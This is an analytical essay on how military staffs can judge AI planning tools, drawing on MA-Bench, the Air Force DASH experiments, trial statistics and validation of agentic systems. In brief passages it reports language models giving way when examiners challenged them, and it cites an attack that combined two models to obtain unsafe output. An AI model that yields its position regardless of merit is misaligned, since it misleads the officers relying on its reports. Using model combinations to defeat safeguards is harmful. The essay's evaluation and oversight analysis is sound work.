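Completeness is harder to score because someone must first know what a draft should contain. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) had planning experts write this down in advance. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, which leads the Thunderforge planning contract and so has a commercial interest in this kind of measurement. The team has released the scenarios, marking lists and graded answers, so outsiders can check the work.

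MA-Bench tests mission analysis, so its results do not measure the quality of courses of action, although errors in the analysis tend to carry over into them.

Each of the ten scenarios has ten to twelve synthetic staff documents, totaling 36,000 to 243,000 characters. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict, partly to test whether the model notices. In a scenario called Gulf Guardian, the United States declares a no-fly zone to protect Cuban civilians. The U.S. commander must also prepare plans for regime change, which still need approval and must stay separate from the protective mission. Each model had to turn a set of documents like this into a brief of at most 3,000 words.

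The experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items. Of these, 1,100 describe something that a good brief should contain, such as the fact that the President declared a no-fly zone. The other 157 describe particular mistakes, such as treating a moderate-confidence assessment as confirmed. A required item is worth 9, 5 or 2 points according to its importance, and a mistake costs 9 or 5. The score for a brief is

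score = (points earned − points lost through mistakes) / points available for required items

For example, a brief might earn 9, 5 and 2 points for three required items and lose 9 points for one possible mistake. A brief that includes the first two items and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that includes all three but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44. A brief that makes the mistake and includes none of the items scores −0.56. One critical mistake therefore lowers the score as much as leaving out one critical finding.

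Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty models. Five of the results show the range.

| Model | Items right | Weighted score | Mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62% | 0.57 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 58% | 0.54 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56% | 0.51 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 0.49 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38% | 0.30 | 4.5 |

Most scores have a margin of error of about 0.08, so the order at the top is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes of the twenty models but came fifth on the weighted score because it left out more than the leaders did. A staff choosing between Astra and Muse Spark would have to decide whether its own planners are better at catching mistakes or filling gaps.

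Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs included 58% of the required items that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that a model had to assemble from several facts, and 33% of the required judgments that appeared in no document. In one brief on Gulf Guardian, Claude Opus 5 listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses in one section and called for the release of evidence of the killings in another. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the purpose of the commander's approach.

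Models were also better at describing the situation than at anticipating decisions. They included 72% of the required items on constraints but only 31% of those on what the commander needed to know before deciding. A draft plan for the bridge, for example, might correctly list the dawn deadline and the no-fire areas but leave out which scout report should make the commander switch to the valley route.

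### Why readers miss what is missing

About 60% of the briefs' failures on required items were outright omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted almost 32,000 failures by keywords in the judge's explanations, which left 28% unclassified. If the sorting is otherwise correct, omissions make up between about 60% and 88% of the failures.

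The test's design raises the share of failures that are omissions, because an item that asks whether a brief contains something will usually fail when the thing is missing. The AI judge also isn't given the scenario documents, so it can't catch an invented fuel figure unless one of the items covers it. The results are good evidence that models leave out much of what planners want, but they don't show that false statements are rare. The wrong unit designations and invented control measures at Fort Polk are a reason to keep checking for false statements too.

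Omissions are hard to find because people usually check a document by comparing each sentence with its source, and a missing sentence never comes up for checking. Suppose a brief should contain 20 findings but has only 12, of which 11 are correct. An officer who checks all 12 can truthfully report that 92% of the brief is accurate, but it contains only 11 of the 20 findings the staff needs, or 55%. The officer can calculate the lower figure only with a separate list of what the brief should contain.

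A brief can cite the right sources and still leave out details that planners need. In Gulf Guardian, one table names seven partner governments and what some of them offer. Claude Opus 5's brief cited that part of the documents three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". An officer who checked the citations would find the right paragraph each time and might well approve the brief, but whoever had to phone the embassies wouldn't know which ones to call.

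A plan can also omit something because people left it out of the data. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) mentions a wargame in which an AI system failed to direct planners' attention to Taiwan, a critical factor, because it was missing from the scenario data. Asking the system to check its work against the same data would probably have produced the same gap.

Inexperience adds to the difficulty. According to War on the Rocks, students at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College used a language model more during mission analysis than in later steps, and more on subjects outside their own expertise. A logistics officer gains most from help with an intelligence estimate, but is also less likely to notice that the estimate lacks a section on enemy air defences. Staffs need specific procedures to find such gaps, not just a general instruction to read carefully.

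The 3,000-word limit explains some of the omissions. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed it, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.70. Models evidently had more relevant material than the limit allowed. A commander's reading time is also limited, so choosing what to leave out is part of the job. But the limit doesn't explain all the omissions, because briefs that never reached it were also weakest on items about the decisions the commander would face.

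### How well planners agree, and the missing human score

Four trained planners each marked the same sample of 190 item verdicts from the model briefs. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss kappa, was 0.42. Kappa measures how much more often people agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the planners agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two planners each fail 60% of the items. If they marked at random at that rate, they would still agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If they actually agree 72% of the time, kappa is (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.42. The raw agreement of 72% therefore overstates how much judgment the planners share.

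The planners split two against two on 26 of the 190 verdicts, even though the questions were narrow and had written pass conditions. They would probably agree less if asked whether a whole plan was good, so a staff shouldn't expect one senior officer's approval to settle that question.

GPT-5.6, the AI judge, agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with each other. Counting it as a fifth planner changed kappa only from 0.42 to 0.41. Its agreement with the planners' majority was nearly the same for inferred judgments (0.51) as for stated facts (0.53), which is evidence against the view that only facts can be scored. The test shows that the judge applies the marking list much as planners do, but it does not show whether a higher score means a better mission analysis. The same doubt arises when an AI system judges moves in a wargame.

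The judge was much less reliable on mistakes. In 22 verdicts about critical mistakes, it found the mistake 45% of the time, while the majority of planners found it 9% of the time. The researchers later corrected thirteen items with reversed wording, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the counts of mistakes per brief are less reliable than the results on missing items.

No human staff wrote a brief for MA-Bench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that writing one would take a planning team a week or more, and they spent the experts' time on the marking lists instead. So a good staff working under the same word limit might score well above 62%, or below it. The score shows roughly how much checking a machine's brief needs, but a planner choosing between the machine and the staff also needs to know how much the staff would miss.

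An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College comes closest to this comparison. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes how fourteen students did a mission analysis by hand in about five hours, while two students with AI agents produced a parallel brief in two hours, or about 70 person-hours compared with 4. It rates the AI brief as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% excluding the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. The AI brief lacked a risk assessment because of a gap in the students' instructions to the agents.

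The experiment is better evidence of speed than of quality. It was a single exercise, and the published account describes no independent or blind marking. The scale is a bigger problem because it defines the human brief as 100%. The AI agents' equivalence score would fall if they found an implied task that the fourteen students missed, and it wouldn't change if both groups missed it.

Experts' impressions of a model are even less informative. Boyce and colleagues put four language models through the War College's oral examination, and all of them passed, with Claude Opus 4.6 averaging an A. The eight examiners knew that they were questioning machines, and their comments ranged from "among the best students I've seen in five years" to "barely passing". The examiners also found that the models gave way when challenged instead of defending a position. Boyce and colleagues conclude that the models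 know strategic concepts, but that the examination doesn't test independent decisions with serious consequences. If a model gives way whether its plan is strong or weak, a planner learns little about the plan by asking the model to defend it.

### Coherent drafts and unmade decisions

Some of the most important things a plan can leave out are decisions. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) describes this problem from his work as a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, where the staff used language models in real campaign planning. The models quickly produced orderly, balanced drafts, which Denzel thinks can hide that nobody has decided which objective matters most.

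Suppose the brigade at the bridge has one artillery battery. Under the draft plan, the battery will "support the assault and protect the northern flank as required". This is accurate and covers both tasks, but if the assault force and the flank guard call for fire at the same moment, the battery commander has no instruction about whom to help first. The brigade commander could have decided this in ten seconds the evening before, but the draft's wording made it seem already decided.

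Denzel argues that better data can't fix this because a commander asserts a priority rather than discovering it in the data. Even if a model learned a commander's preferences and predicted the choice correctly, the commander would still have to adopt the prediction and accept responsibility for what happened to the flank. A checklist has a similar limit. One MA-Bench item checks whether the Gulf Guardian brief recognises the tension between protecting civilians and preparing for regime change. It can catch a brief that ignores the tension, but the commander has to decide how much risk to accept on either side.

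Denzel's staff made good use of the same fluency by asking models for several ways to describe the command's purpose, which combines military readiness, alliance management and diplomacy. Each version was coherent but had a different flaw, usually that it put one role above another without a good reason. The planners concluded that no single description would work and recommended that the commander keep three roles with separate missions. This is one participant's account, and a staff without AI might have reached the same answer more slowly. The example is close to what Pfaff means by fit, because none of the drafts was right and the value came from what the planners did with them.

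Denzel recommends that staffs show commanders where each machine-made version fails and which choices it leaves open. For the battery, that would mean adding one line to the briefing slide stating that the commander must say now which unit gets fire if both call for it at once.

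## What a track record can show

A staff judging whether a machine's plan will work would naturally look first at the tool's record on earlier problems. The best-known public record comes from three US Air Force experiments in 2025 called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each experiment, software companies and a team of military programmers built planning tools in about two weeks, and the Air Force compared the results with the work of unaided battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

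### Three experiments in 2025

The first DASH experiment, in April, dealt with which actions a crew could take against a given target or other object. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that battle managers first worked a scenario unaided, then similar but not identical ones with the new tools. Average decision time fell seven-fold, and the machines made about as many errors as people did. Changing the scenarios stopped participants from repeating their answers. But everyone had practised once before using the tools, so some of the gain may be due to practice. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the two effects.

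DASH-2, held in July, focused on matching weapons to targets. Each option combined weapons, aircraft and sensors for one target, so it was much smaller in scope than a brigade's plan for a bridge. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the machines generated options in under ten seconds, and two vendors each produced more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in an hour. The department described the machines' accuracy as on par with human performance.

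Equal error rates tell a planner little unless one of the rates is known. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that ran the experiment, was more cautious than the official release. He said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software matching an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. An officer would need to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch that kind of mistake. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he also called the errors subtle rather than blatant, and said two weeks was too short to build in all the checks.

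One vendor's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. That figure is a prediction, and nobody reported testing it. Developers who have just studied a set of failures can nearly always find a change that removes them. Only testing on new problems can show whether the change helps elsewhere or causes other errors.

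DASH-3, held in September, required fuller courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems produced options in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

### Claims about speed

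Reported speed gains depend heavily on what people count. In DASH-2, according to Claude, the machine generated ten options in about eight seconds, while humans generated three in about 16 minutes. The machine finished its batch 120 times faster, and Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference per option. Ohlund reported a sixteen-fold gain for the same experiment. None of these figures measures how long it takes to get one option good enough to use, which should matter most to a staff that will execute only one.

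Scale AI makes a more modest claim in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for its e-book on military planning. The advertisement promises "real-world results" from Thunderforge, the company's project for the Pentagon, which combines Scale AI's agents with Anduril's software and Microsoft's language models (DefenseScoop, 2025). But it doesn't say that the 36% is one of those results, and it doesn't give the baseline, the number of plans or the way the time was measured. The number is also ambiguous, because planning 36% faster, as in the title, would cut a 50-hour job to about 37 hours, while 36% less planning time, as in the text, would cut it to 32.

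For now, the 36% is a vendor's claim about speed. It is not evidence about p, the chance that an option is sound, although the hours saved can help a staff that uses them to check options.

### What the 97% leaves open

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* attributes the DASH-3 scoring only to the Air Force. Neither that article nor Henley's official account names the judges, says whether they knew which options came from software, or gives the number of problems used to calculate either percentage. These details matter because tactical validity is partly a matter of opinion. The planners who marked MA-Bench often disagreed about much narrower questions, and a judge who hopes a tool will succeed can unintentionally settle many borderline cases in its favour.

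The 97% is also the score of the best tool from a test with seven teams, and the two accounts don't give the other tools' scores. Picking a winner after the test tends to inflate its score, because the winner is usually both good and lucky. If seven tools each produced viable options for 90% of problems and were each tested on 30 problems, any one of them would have an 18% chance of getting at least 29 right, or about 97%. The chance that at least one of the seven would do so is 76%, if their results are independent. The organisers would then probably report viability of 97% or more for a tool whose true rate was 90%. In practice the tools would tend to fail on the same hard problems, which makes the effect smaller. Testing the winner again on fresh problems and reporting only the second score would avoid this inflation.

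The winning software also depended on work people did beforehand. Ohlund said its developers had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form the tool could use. The score therefore reflects both the software and this preparation, and the time of under a minute presumably leaves the preparation out. A brigade that receives a badly formatted order at midnight may have nobody to do this work. A captain who took part in DASH-2 had seen tools give inaccurate results or fail to recognise a particular message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better. Running the same tool on the raw documents would show how much of the 97% depends on preparation.

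The human score is low partly because the organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and one hour to solve them under pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people under stress forgot parts of it. The comparison is reasonably fair to the software as a test of unfamiliar, hurried work. But a staff that has rehearsed a kind of mission for months needs to use its own success rate for the fallback, which could be well above 48%.

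DASH-3 also measured viability rather than soundness. War on the Rocks describes the test as essentially whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, so at most 97% of the options for those problems were sound. DASH-3 didn't report what share of the viable options were also sound, and the decision depends on that share. If it were 85%, the overall figure would be 82% (0.97 × 0.85), just above the 80% threshold for the safe brigade at the bridge. If it were 80%, the overall figure would be 78%, and the brigade should wait.

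The 97% also doesn't show that developers had fixed the error Claude described. The DASH-3 simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields and delays by hand. In the account, Henley doesn't say whether any problem required a tool to notice that cloud would blind an infrared weapon.

The enemy may also have been easy to beat. An officer who helped run DASH-2 described its scenario as a generic contest between two sides, and the published accounts don't say whether the enemy changed its behaviour in response to the plans. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers a later DASH, quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios". An adaptive enemy would weaken any track record, because it learns from the same operations as the staff. If a tool's first ten plans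 all succeed by crossing a river at the widest ford, the enemy is likely to mine that ford before the eleventh.

The 2026 experiments haven't produced a better number. The account of the later DASH gives no viability rate, and neither does *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), which covers a May event called MASH that joined tools from the earlier sprints into one workflow. Operators served as "expert evaluators" with the developers sitting directly behind them, and the developers changed the tools during the event. The quality and number of options rose sharply in the second week. Because both the tools and the users' skill were changing, the event was a poor way to grade the software, though a sensible way to improve it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the analysis was still under way.

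Participants liked the tools anyway. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, said in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* that the 2025 versions were "not perfect" but that operators would love to have them tomorrow. Ohlund thought none of the six companies' tools in DASH-3 was ready for operational use.

### How many trials a claim needs

A fair, blind test would still leave doubt if it was short. The simplest case is a tool that hasn't failed yet. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians often take as an upper bound the failure rate that would make so clean a record only 5% likely:

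(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 20 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 15%. Planners need 99 trials without a failure to lower that bound to 3% and support a claim that at least 97% of a tool's options are sound. If one trial fails, they need 157 trials in total.

If each of the three orders from the Fort Polk rotation had tested one machine option, 99 trials would have taken 33 rotations. No brigade will collect that much evidence on whole plans by itself, and the software would change many times over that period. Small components are easier to test. A staff can learn a great deal about a tool's arithmetic by checking 99 march times against a map in an afternoon, but it may still know very little about the quality of the tool's plans.

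Most tools fail sometimes, and a staff then needs an interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. In the accounts above, the Air Force hasn't said how many problems its 97% covers, so these samples are hypothetical. The intervals use the standard Wilson method.

| Result | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 29 of 30 | 97% | 83% to 99% |
| 97 of 100 | 97% | 92% to 99% |
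| 290 of 300 | 97% | 94% to 98% |

If these trials had measured soundness, a staff with an 80% threshold could act on any of the three results. A staff with more to lose and a 90% threshold couldn't rely on the result of 29 out of 30, because its interval extends down to 83%.

Small samples are better at showing that one method beat another by a wide margin. If people had produced 12 viable options out of 25, which is also 48%, their interval would run from 30% to 67%, entirely below the first row's lower bound of 83%. So luck probably doesn't explain why the best tool beat people in DASH-3, even if the sample was modest. The tool's exact score is much less certain, as is the reason for the gap.

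The same arithmetic applies to Ohlund's statement that his team observed no hallucinations, or false outputs, during DASH-3. If the team closely checked 100 independent outputs, up to 3% of outputs could still contain a hallucination. If it checked 10, up to about 26% could (the shortcut 3/n is less accurate for such small samples).

### Why 6,000 options are nearer to 20 trials

DASH-2 also has the problem of small samples. Each of two vendors produced over 6,000 solutions, but to only about 20 problems, or roughly 300 for each, and solutions to the same problem tend to fail together. If a tool has no data on the cloud over a target, every option that relies on an infrared weapon there has the same flaw, and generating another hundred such options tests nothing new.

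If a tool gets every option right on 19 of the 20 problems and every option wrong on the last, it scores 5,700 out of 6,000, or 95%. Treating the options as 6,000 independent trials gives a confidence interval of 94% to 96%. Counting by problem gives 19 out of 20, with an interval of 76% to 99%. The wider interval is the right one for a planner about to give the tool a new problem.

Real options for one problem aren't perfect copies, so the truth lies somewhere between these extremes. A common formula for it is

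effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where N is the total number of options, m is the number per problem, and r is how strongly the results for the same problem go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With N at 6,000 and m at 300, complete dependence gives 20 effective trials. An r of 0.5 gives 40, and even a weak link of 0.1 gives only 194. The 20 problems may not be fully independent either, since they came from one scenario within one hour. And the second vendor's 6,000 solutions were apparently answers to the same problems, so they help in comparing the vendors but don't widen the range of situations.

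A long list of options also provides less safety when the options depend on the same conditions. If ten options each have a 70% chance of being viable and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten fail is about six in a million. If all ten fail only when the weather is bad, that chance is 30%. An officer can find out which case is closer by asking what single fact would make every option fail.

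The share of problems for which the top-ranked option was sound would probably be more useful to the staff than an average over 300 options. The DASH-2 tools ranked their recommendations, and a busy battle manager will look mostly at the first few. The evaluators could calculate this share from the same experiment, and readers would easily see that it came from about 20 trials.

### Updating, and discounting old results

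A staff rarely has to start from nothing or wait for 99 trials. Bayes' rule combines a starting belief with new results, and in this setting it comes down to adding counts. The staff expresses its starting belief as a number of imaginary past cases and adds the real ones:

estimate = (starting sound cases + observed sound cases) / (all starting and observed cases)

Suppose a brigade has read about DASH and starts with a cautious estimate that 80% of the tool's options are sound. It gives this estimate little weight, as if it had seen only five options, four of them sound. Over several exercises it reviews 20 of the tool's options and judges 18 sound. The new estimate is (4 + 18)/(5 + 20), or 88%. A staff with firmer doubts could start with more imaginary cases, so the same results would change its estimate less.

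One more unsound option would lower the estimate only from 88% to 85%. That small change is right for an isolated failure, but sometimes the staff can tell why an option failed. If it failed because the tool ignores cloud, the staff should expect trouble on nearly every cloudy day and change its estimate very little for clear days. Adding the failure to a single overall count would understate the risk on cloudy days and overstate it on clear ones.

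Using these counts also means assuming that the next problem resembles the previous ones. If the vendor installs a new model, or the brigade moves from Europe to the Pacific, the old results still provide some evidence, but less, so the staff can multiply them by a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of one-fifth, the 18 sound and 2 unsound cases become 3.6 and 0.4. The estimate falls to (4 + 3.6)/(5 + 4), or 84%, and new results will change it faster because it is based on nine cases instead of 25. If only three of the first five options from the new model are sound, the estimate drops to 76%. Without the discount it would be 83%, and a brigade with a threshold of 80% would keep adopting the tool's plans.

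No formula gives the right weight for old cases, so a staff has to judge how similar the new problems are to the old ones in terrain, enemy, data feeds and software. If the system can choose its own tools and steps, its old cases may need even less weight after an update. Finding the weight that would change the decision is often easier. In this example the estimate reaches 80% at a weight of exactly one-half, so the officers only have to agree on whether an old case is at least half as informative as a new one. If they can't agree, they can use the fallback while they collect a few more cases.

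DASH now deserves considerably less weight as evidence, because its tools were two-week prototypes from 2025 and the models available to planners have changed a great deal since. Newer tools may well be better, but a planner would be guessing how much better and whether they still make the same mistakes.

### What to write down

All this requires someone to keep a record, preferably in a form that brigades can pool. From a bare tally of good and bad plans, the staff can't estimate crossings and marches separately or discount results from an old version. A useful record has an entry like this for every option the staff seriously considers.

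| Entry | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Problem type | Crossing against a defended bank | To keep crossings apart from road marches |
| Conditions | Night, low cloud, radio link down | To find out when quality drops |
| Version | Model, prompt and map data | To decide which cases to discount |
| Planner's estimate | 85% likely to be sound | To test the planner's calibration |
| Edits | Replaced infrared weapon, 12 minutes | To separate the tool's work from the staff's |
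| Decision and reason | Rejected, ford too deep for trucks | To check the reason later |
| Result | Not executed | To avoid counting it as a success or failure |

The planner has to write down the estimate before anyone knows the result, because after a plan fails, people remember having doubted it more than they did. The log should also account for edits, because staffs seldom use a draft untouched. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH-3 participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", meaning good foundations that still needed work, which is different from an 80% chance of being sound. If her crew finishes such a plan and it succeeds, the log should credit the finished plan and record that the original draft needed repair.

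Results also need careful interpretation, because chance conditions such as fog or flooding can make a bad plan succeed or a good one fail. After an operation, an officer who doesn't know how it ended can judge whether the option was sound given what the staff knew beforehand. The log then records both the result and this judgment. If the two repeatedly disagree, the staff's idea of a sound plan may be missing something.

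The largest gap in any log comes from the options that nobody executed. Ohlund rightly describes it as a strength that machines can explore many courses of action while people execute only some, but the rest never produce an outcome. Suppose a staff considers 100 of a tool's options and executes the 30 it likes best, of which 27 prove sound, a success rate of 90%. The tool's overall rate could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the 70 rejected options was sound, to 97%, if all of them were. The log will also show bad plans that the staff adopted but not good ones that it rejected, so a staff with an unreasonable dislike of the tool could go years without seeing any evidence that the dislike is mistaken.

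Officers can recover some of the missing information. They can measure the ford that was supposedly too deep or, in training, occasionally carry out an option they would have rejected. The staff can also give reviewers a random sample of rejected options without telling them where the options came from or what the staff decided. If the reviewers examine 20 of the 70 and find 8 sound, the best estimate is that 28 of the rejected options were sound. That puts the tool's overall rate at 55%, with a plausible range of roughly 42% to 70%. With a threshold of 80%, the staff was still right to reject these options unless it had some way to identify the sound ones, because only about 40% were sound.

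## What validation should establish before use

Before a staff starts using a planning tool, somebody has to decide whether planners may use it, and for which jobs. Armed forces usually divide this work into verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the developers built what the specification asked for, for example that the program adds up fuel correctly. Validation checks that the results match the real world closely enough for the intended use, for example that trucks burn as much fuel on a muddy road as the program calculates. A program can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification contains a wrong fuel table. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the tool for a stated purpose.

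An assurance case sets out in writing why the official should accept the tool. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) finds that the argument is usually the weak part for the newest planning tools. A vendor may clearly claim that its tool plans workable resupply and have genuine evidence from an exercise in Germany, where the tool produced 200 good plans. The vendor still needs an argument for why the tool's plan for a Pacific island in the wet season should work too.

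### A case for one resupply task

Suppose a brigade wants a language-model tool to plan the nightly delivery of fuel and ammunition to its battalions. The claim that the tool writes good logistics plans is too broad to test. The brigade could make a narrower claim and add a separate program as a safeguard. This program would recalculate the fuel use and bridge loads in every option and release only the options within the limits.

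| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For resupply by road with up to 60 trucks and the current data feeds, no released option sends a truck farther than its fuel allows or over a bridge too weak for it |
| Test evidence | No violations in 300 varied problems, with five runs of each; no option released in 40 further problems with missing or contradictory data |
| Field evidence | Engineers measured 30 bridges, and drivers recorded fuel use on 50 trips |
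| Left out | Ambushes, priorities, and whether the convoy should go at all |
| Owner | The brigade logistics officer, who can withdraw the tool |

The argument has four steps.

1. The testers used the same model version, prompt and data feeds that the brigade will use.
2. Their problems covered the whole range in the claim, including long and short routes, full and partial loads, and day and night.
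3. Another team wrote the checking program, and it will check every option in use just as it did in the tests.
4. The program's figures for bridges and fuel agree with what engineers and drivers measured.

The fourth step protects against errors shared by the tool and the checking program. If the database lists a 20-ton bridge as a 40-ton bridge, the tool will send heavy trucks over it and the checking program will approve the route. An engineer inspecting the bridge could find the error, but another 3,000 test problems wouldn't reveal it.

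The case also needs expiry conditions. The brigade goes back to planning by hand, and retests the tool, when any of these happens:

- The vendor changes the model, or the staff changes the prompt or a data feed.
- The bridge survey is more than 14 days old, or floods or shelling hit the area.
- A convoy has more than 60 trucks or includes a type of vehicle that the tests left out.
- A released option breaks a limit.
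- Ninety days pass, in case something has changed without anyone noticing.

The case addresses viability rather than soundness, but it lets the officers spend less time recalculating fuel and more time studying where the enemy could attack the route.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

In a research programme at Arcadia Impact, Richard and colleagues studied "agentic" systems, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. These systems may also keep a memory between sessions and hand parts of the work to other agents. The team took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and examined what each practice assumed about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and concluded that agentic systems weaken all of them.

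| Assumption | How a planning tool can weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that screens the main attack both look like "one reassignment" |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The tool decides which sensors and databases to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | An ally's system joins after certification |
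| Repeated runs come from one stable process | Two staffs get different plans from the same inputs |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories alter the plans while the version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The tool reorders priorities, perhaps because it misread the commander |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Supply, strike and reconnaissance plans use different timetables |
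| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than officers can review them |

Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from how the systems and the test methods work, without running an experiment. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already handle some of these weaknesses. Their analysis excludes tools that answer a single request and remember nothing, so an officer who pastes an order into a fresh chatbot session has fewer of these problems than a headquarters using something like the Pentagon's Agent Network.

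### Same inputs, different plans

Two brigades can give the same tool the same order, map and estimate of the enemy and receive different courses of action, even if neither staff makes a mistake. One might receive a fast move down the road and the other a slow approach through the valley. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an agent builds each step on the one before, so small differences can grow. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of coming out the same in both headquarters, all 20 will match only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

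A tool that makes random choices can produce different plans for the same situation. Even if both plans are good, a staff that reruns the tool and gets a new plan may think the situation has changed when only the random choices have. Planning time also varies, so one brigade may wait longer than its neighbour for an option.

A single test run is therefore weak evidence of how well such a tool performs. Richard and colleagues recommend repeating the same task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and recording how much the results vary. The average can hide whether failures are concentrated in particular problems. Suppose two tools each produce 80 sound plans in 100 runs, with ten runs on each of ten problems. Tool A is right every time on eight problems and never on the other two, while tool B is right eight times in ten on every problem. Rerunning tool A after a failure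 is useless, whereas rerunning tool B will probably produce a sound plan, though the staff still has to recognise it.

The same variation can make an upgrade look better than it is. Richard and colleagues cite research on ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between runs. If a vendor's new version scores three points higher on one run, the gain may be due to chance.

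### Memory and re-baselining

A tool with memory can change its behavior without a software update. Suppose a scout reports on Monday that the northern bridge is under water, and the tool stores the bridge as unusable. By Thursday the water has gone down, but the tool still sends every convoy by a longer route. Its version number hasn't changed, so the usual procedures don't require a new test.

Richard and colleagues describe a similar case in a naval task group. The system passes sensor observations and its inferences to the next watch without distinguishing them, so the relieving officer can't tell what a radar detected from what the software inferred. Wiping the memory at every change of watch would return the system to the state in which it was tested, but would also remove the continuity that made it useful.

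One proposed remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the system as testers certified it, and periodically give it and the copy in use the same sample of real problems. Suppose two fresh copies chose different routes on 3 of 20 problems during testing, and a month later the brigade's copy and the frozen copy differ on 11 of 20. That increase is too large to attribute to ordinary variation.

The difference may be justified, since the brigade's copy may have learned that a road is mined. The staff can find the cause by removing one stored item at a time and rerunning the problem several times for each. If the old flood report is the cause, somebody has to correct it and everything the tool derived from it, such as a fuel estimate that assumed the detour. The brigade can then record a new baseline, but it should also keep the frozen copy, because a monitor that compares the tool only with its own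 recent behaviour may miss a slow decline.

Validation may be hard in practice. Deployed systems rarely record where each stored item came from, and many of the methods that Richard and colleagues survey exist only in preprints and have never been tried in a headquarters.

### Valid subplans that clash

A planning agent may give supply, strikes and reconnaissance to separate subagents. For the attack on the bridge, suppose the supply plan sends fuel trucks across at 05:00, while the artillery plan shells the far bank until 05:30. The artillery also needs the brigade's only drone to observe its fire, but the reconnaissance plan keeps the drone over the valley until 06:00. Each plan passes its own checks, but together they send the trucks into friendly fire. Officers often catch such conflicts when they coordinate with one another, but Richard and colleagues point out that this check disappears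 when software coordinates the plans.

Testing the subplans separately can't measure the risk that they clash. If each of the three has an independent 95% chance of being valid, all three are valid 86% of the time. If they clash in one in ten of those cases, the whole plan is valid 77% of the time, below the 80% that the safe brigade at the bridge requires.

A staff can find clashes more easily if each subagent lists the times, places and equipment its plan assumes and a program compares the lists. This would catch the clashes involving the trucks and the drone, but not an assumption that all three plans share, such as that the enemy's reserve will stay in camp.

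Adding or replacing a subagent should also require validating the whole system again. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model alone had complied less than 3% of the time. The attacker chose that combination deliberately, so the figures don't apply to a staff tool, but they do show that models that are safe alone can be unsafe in combination.

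### Why narrow claims survive

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave. Narrower claims, such as those about measured variation between runs, remain possible if the methods for supporting them mature.

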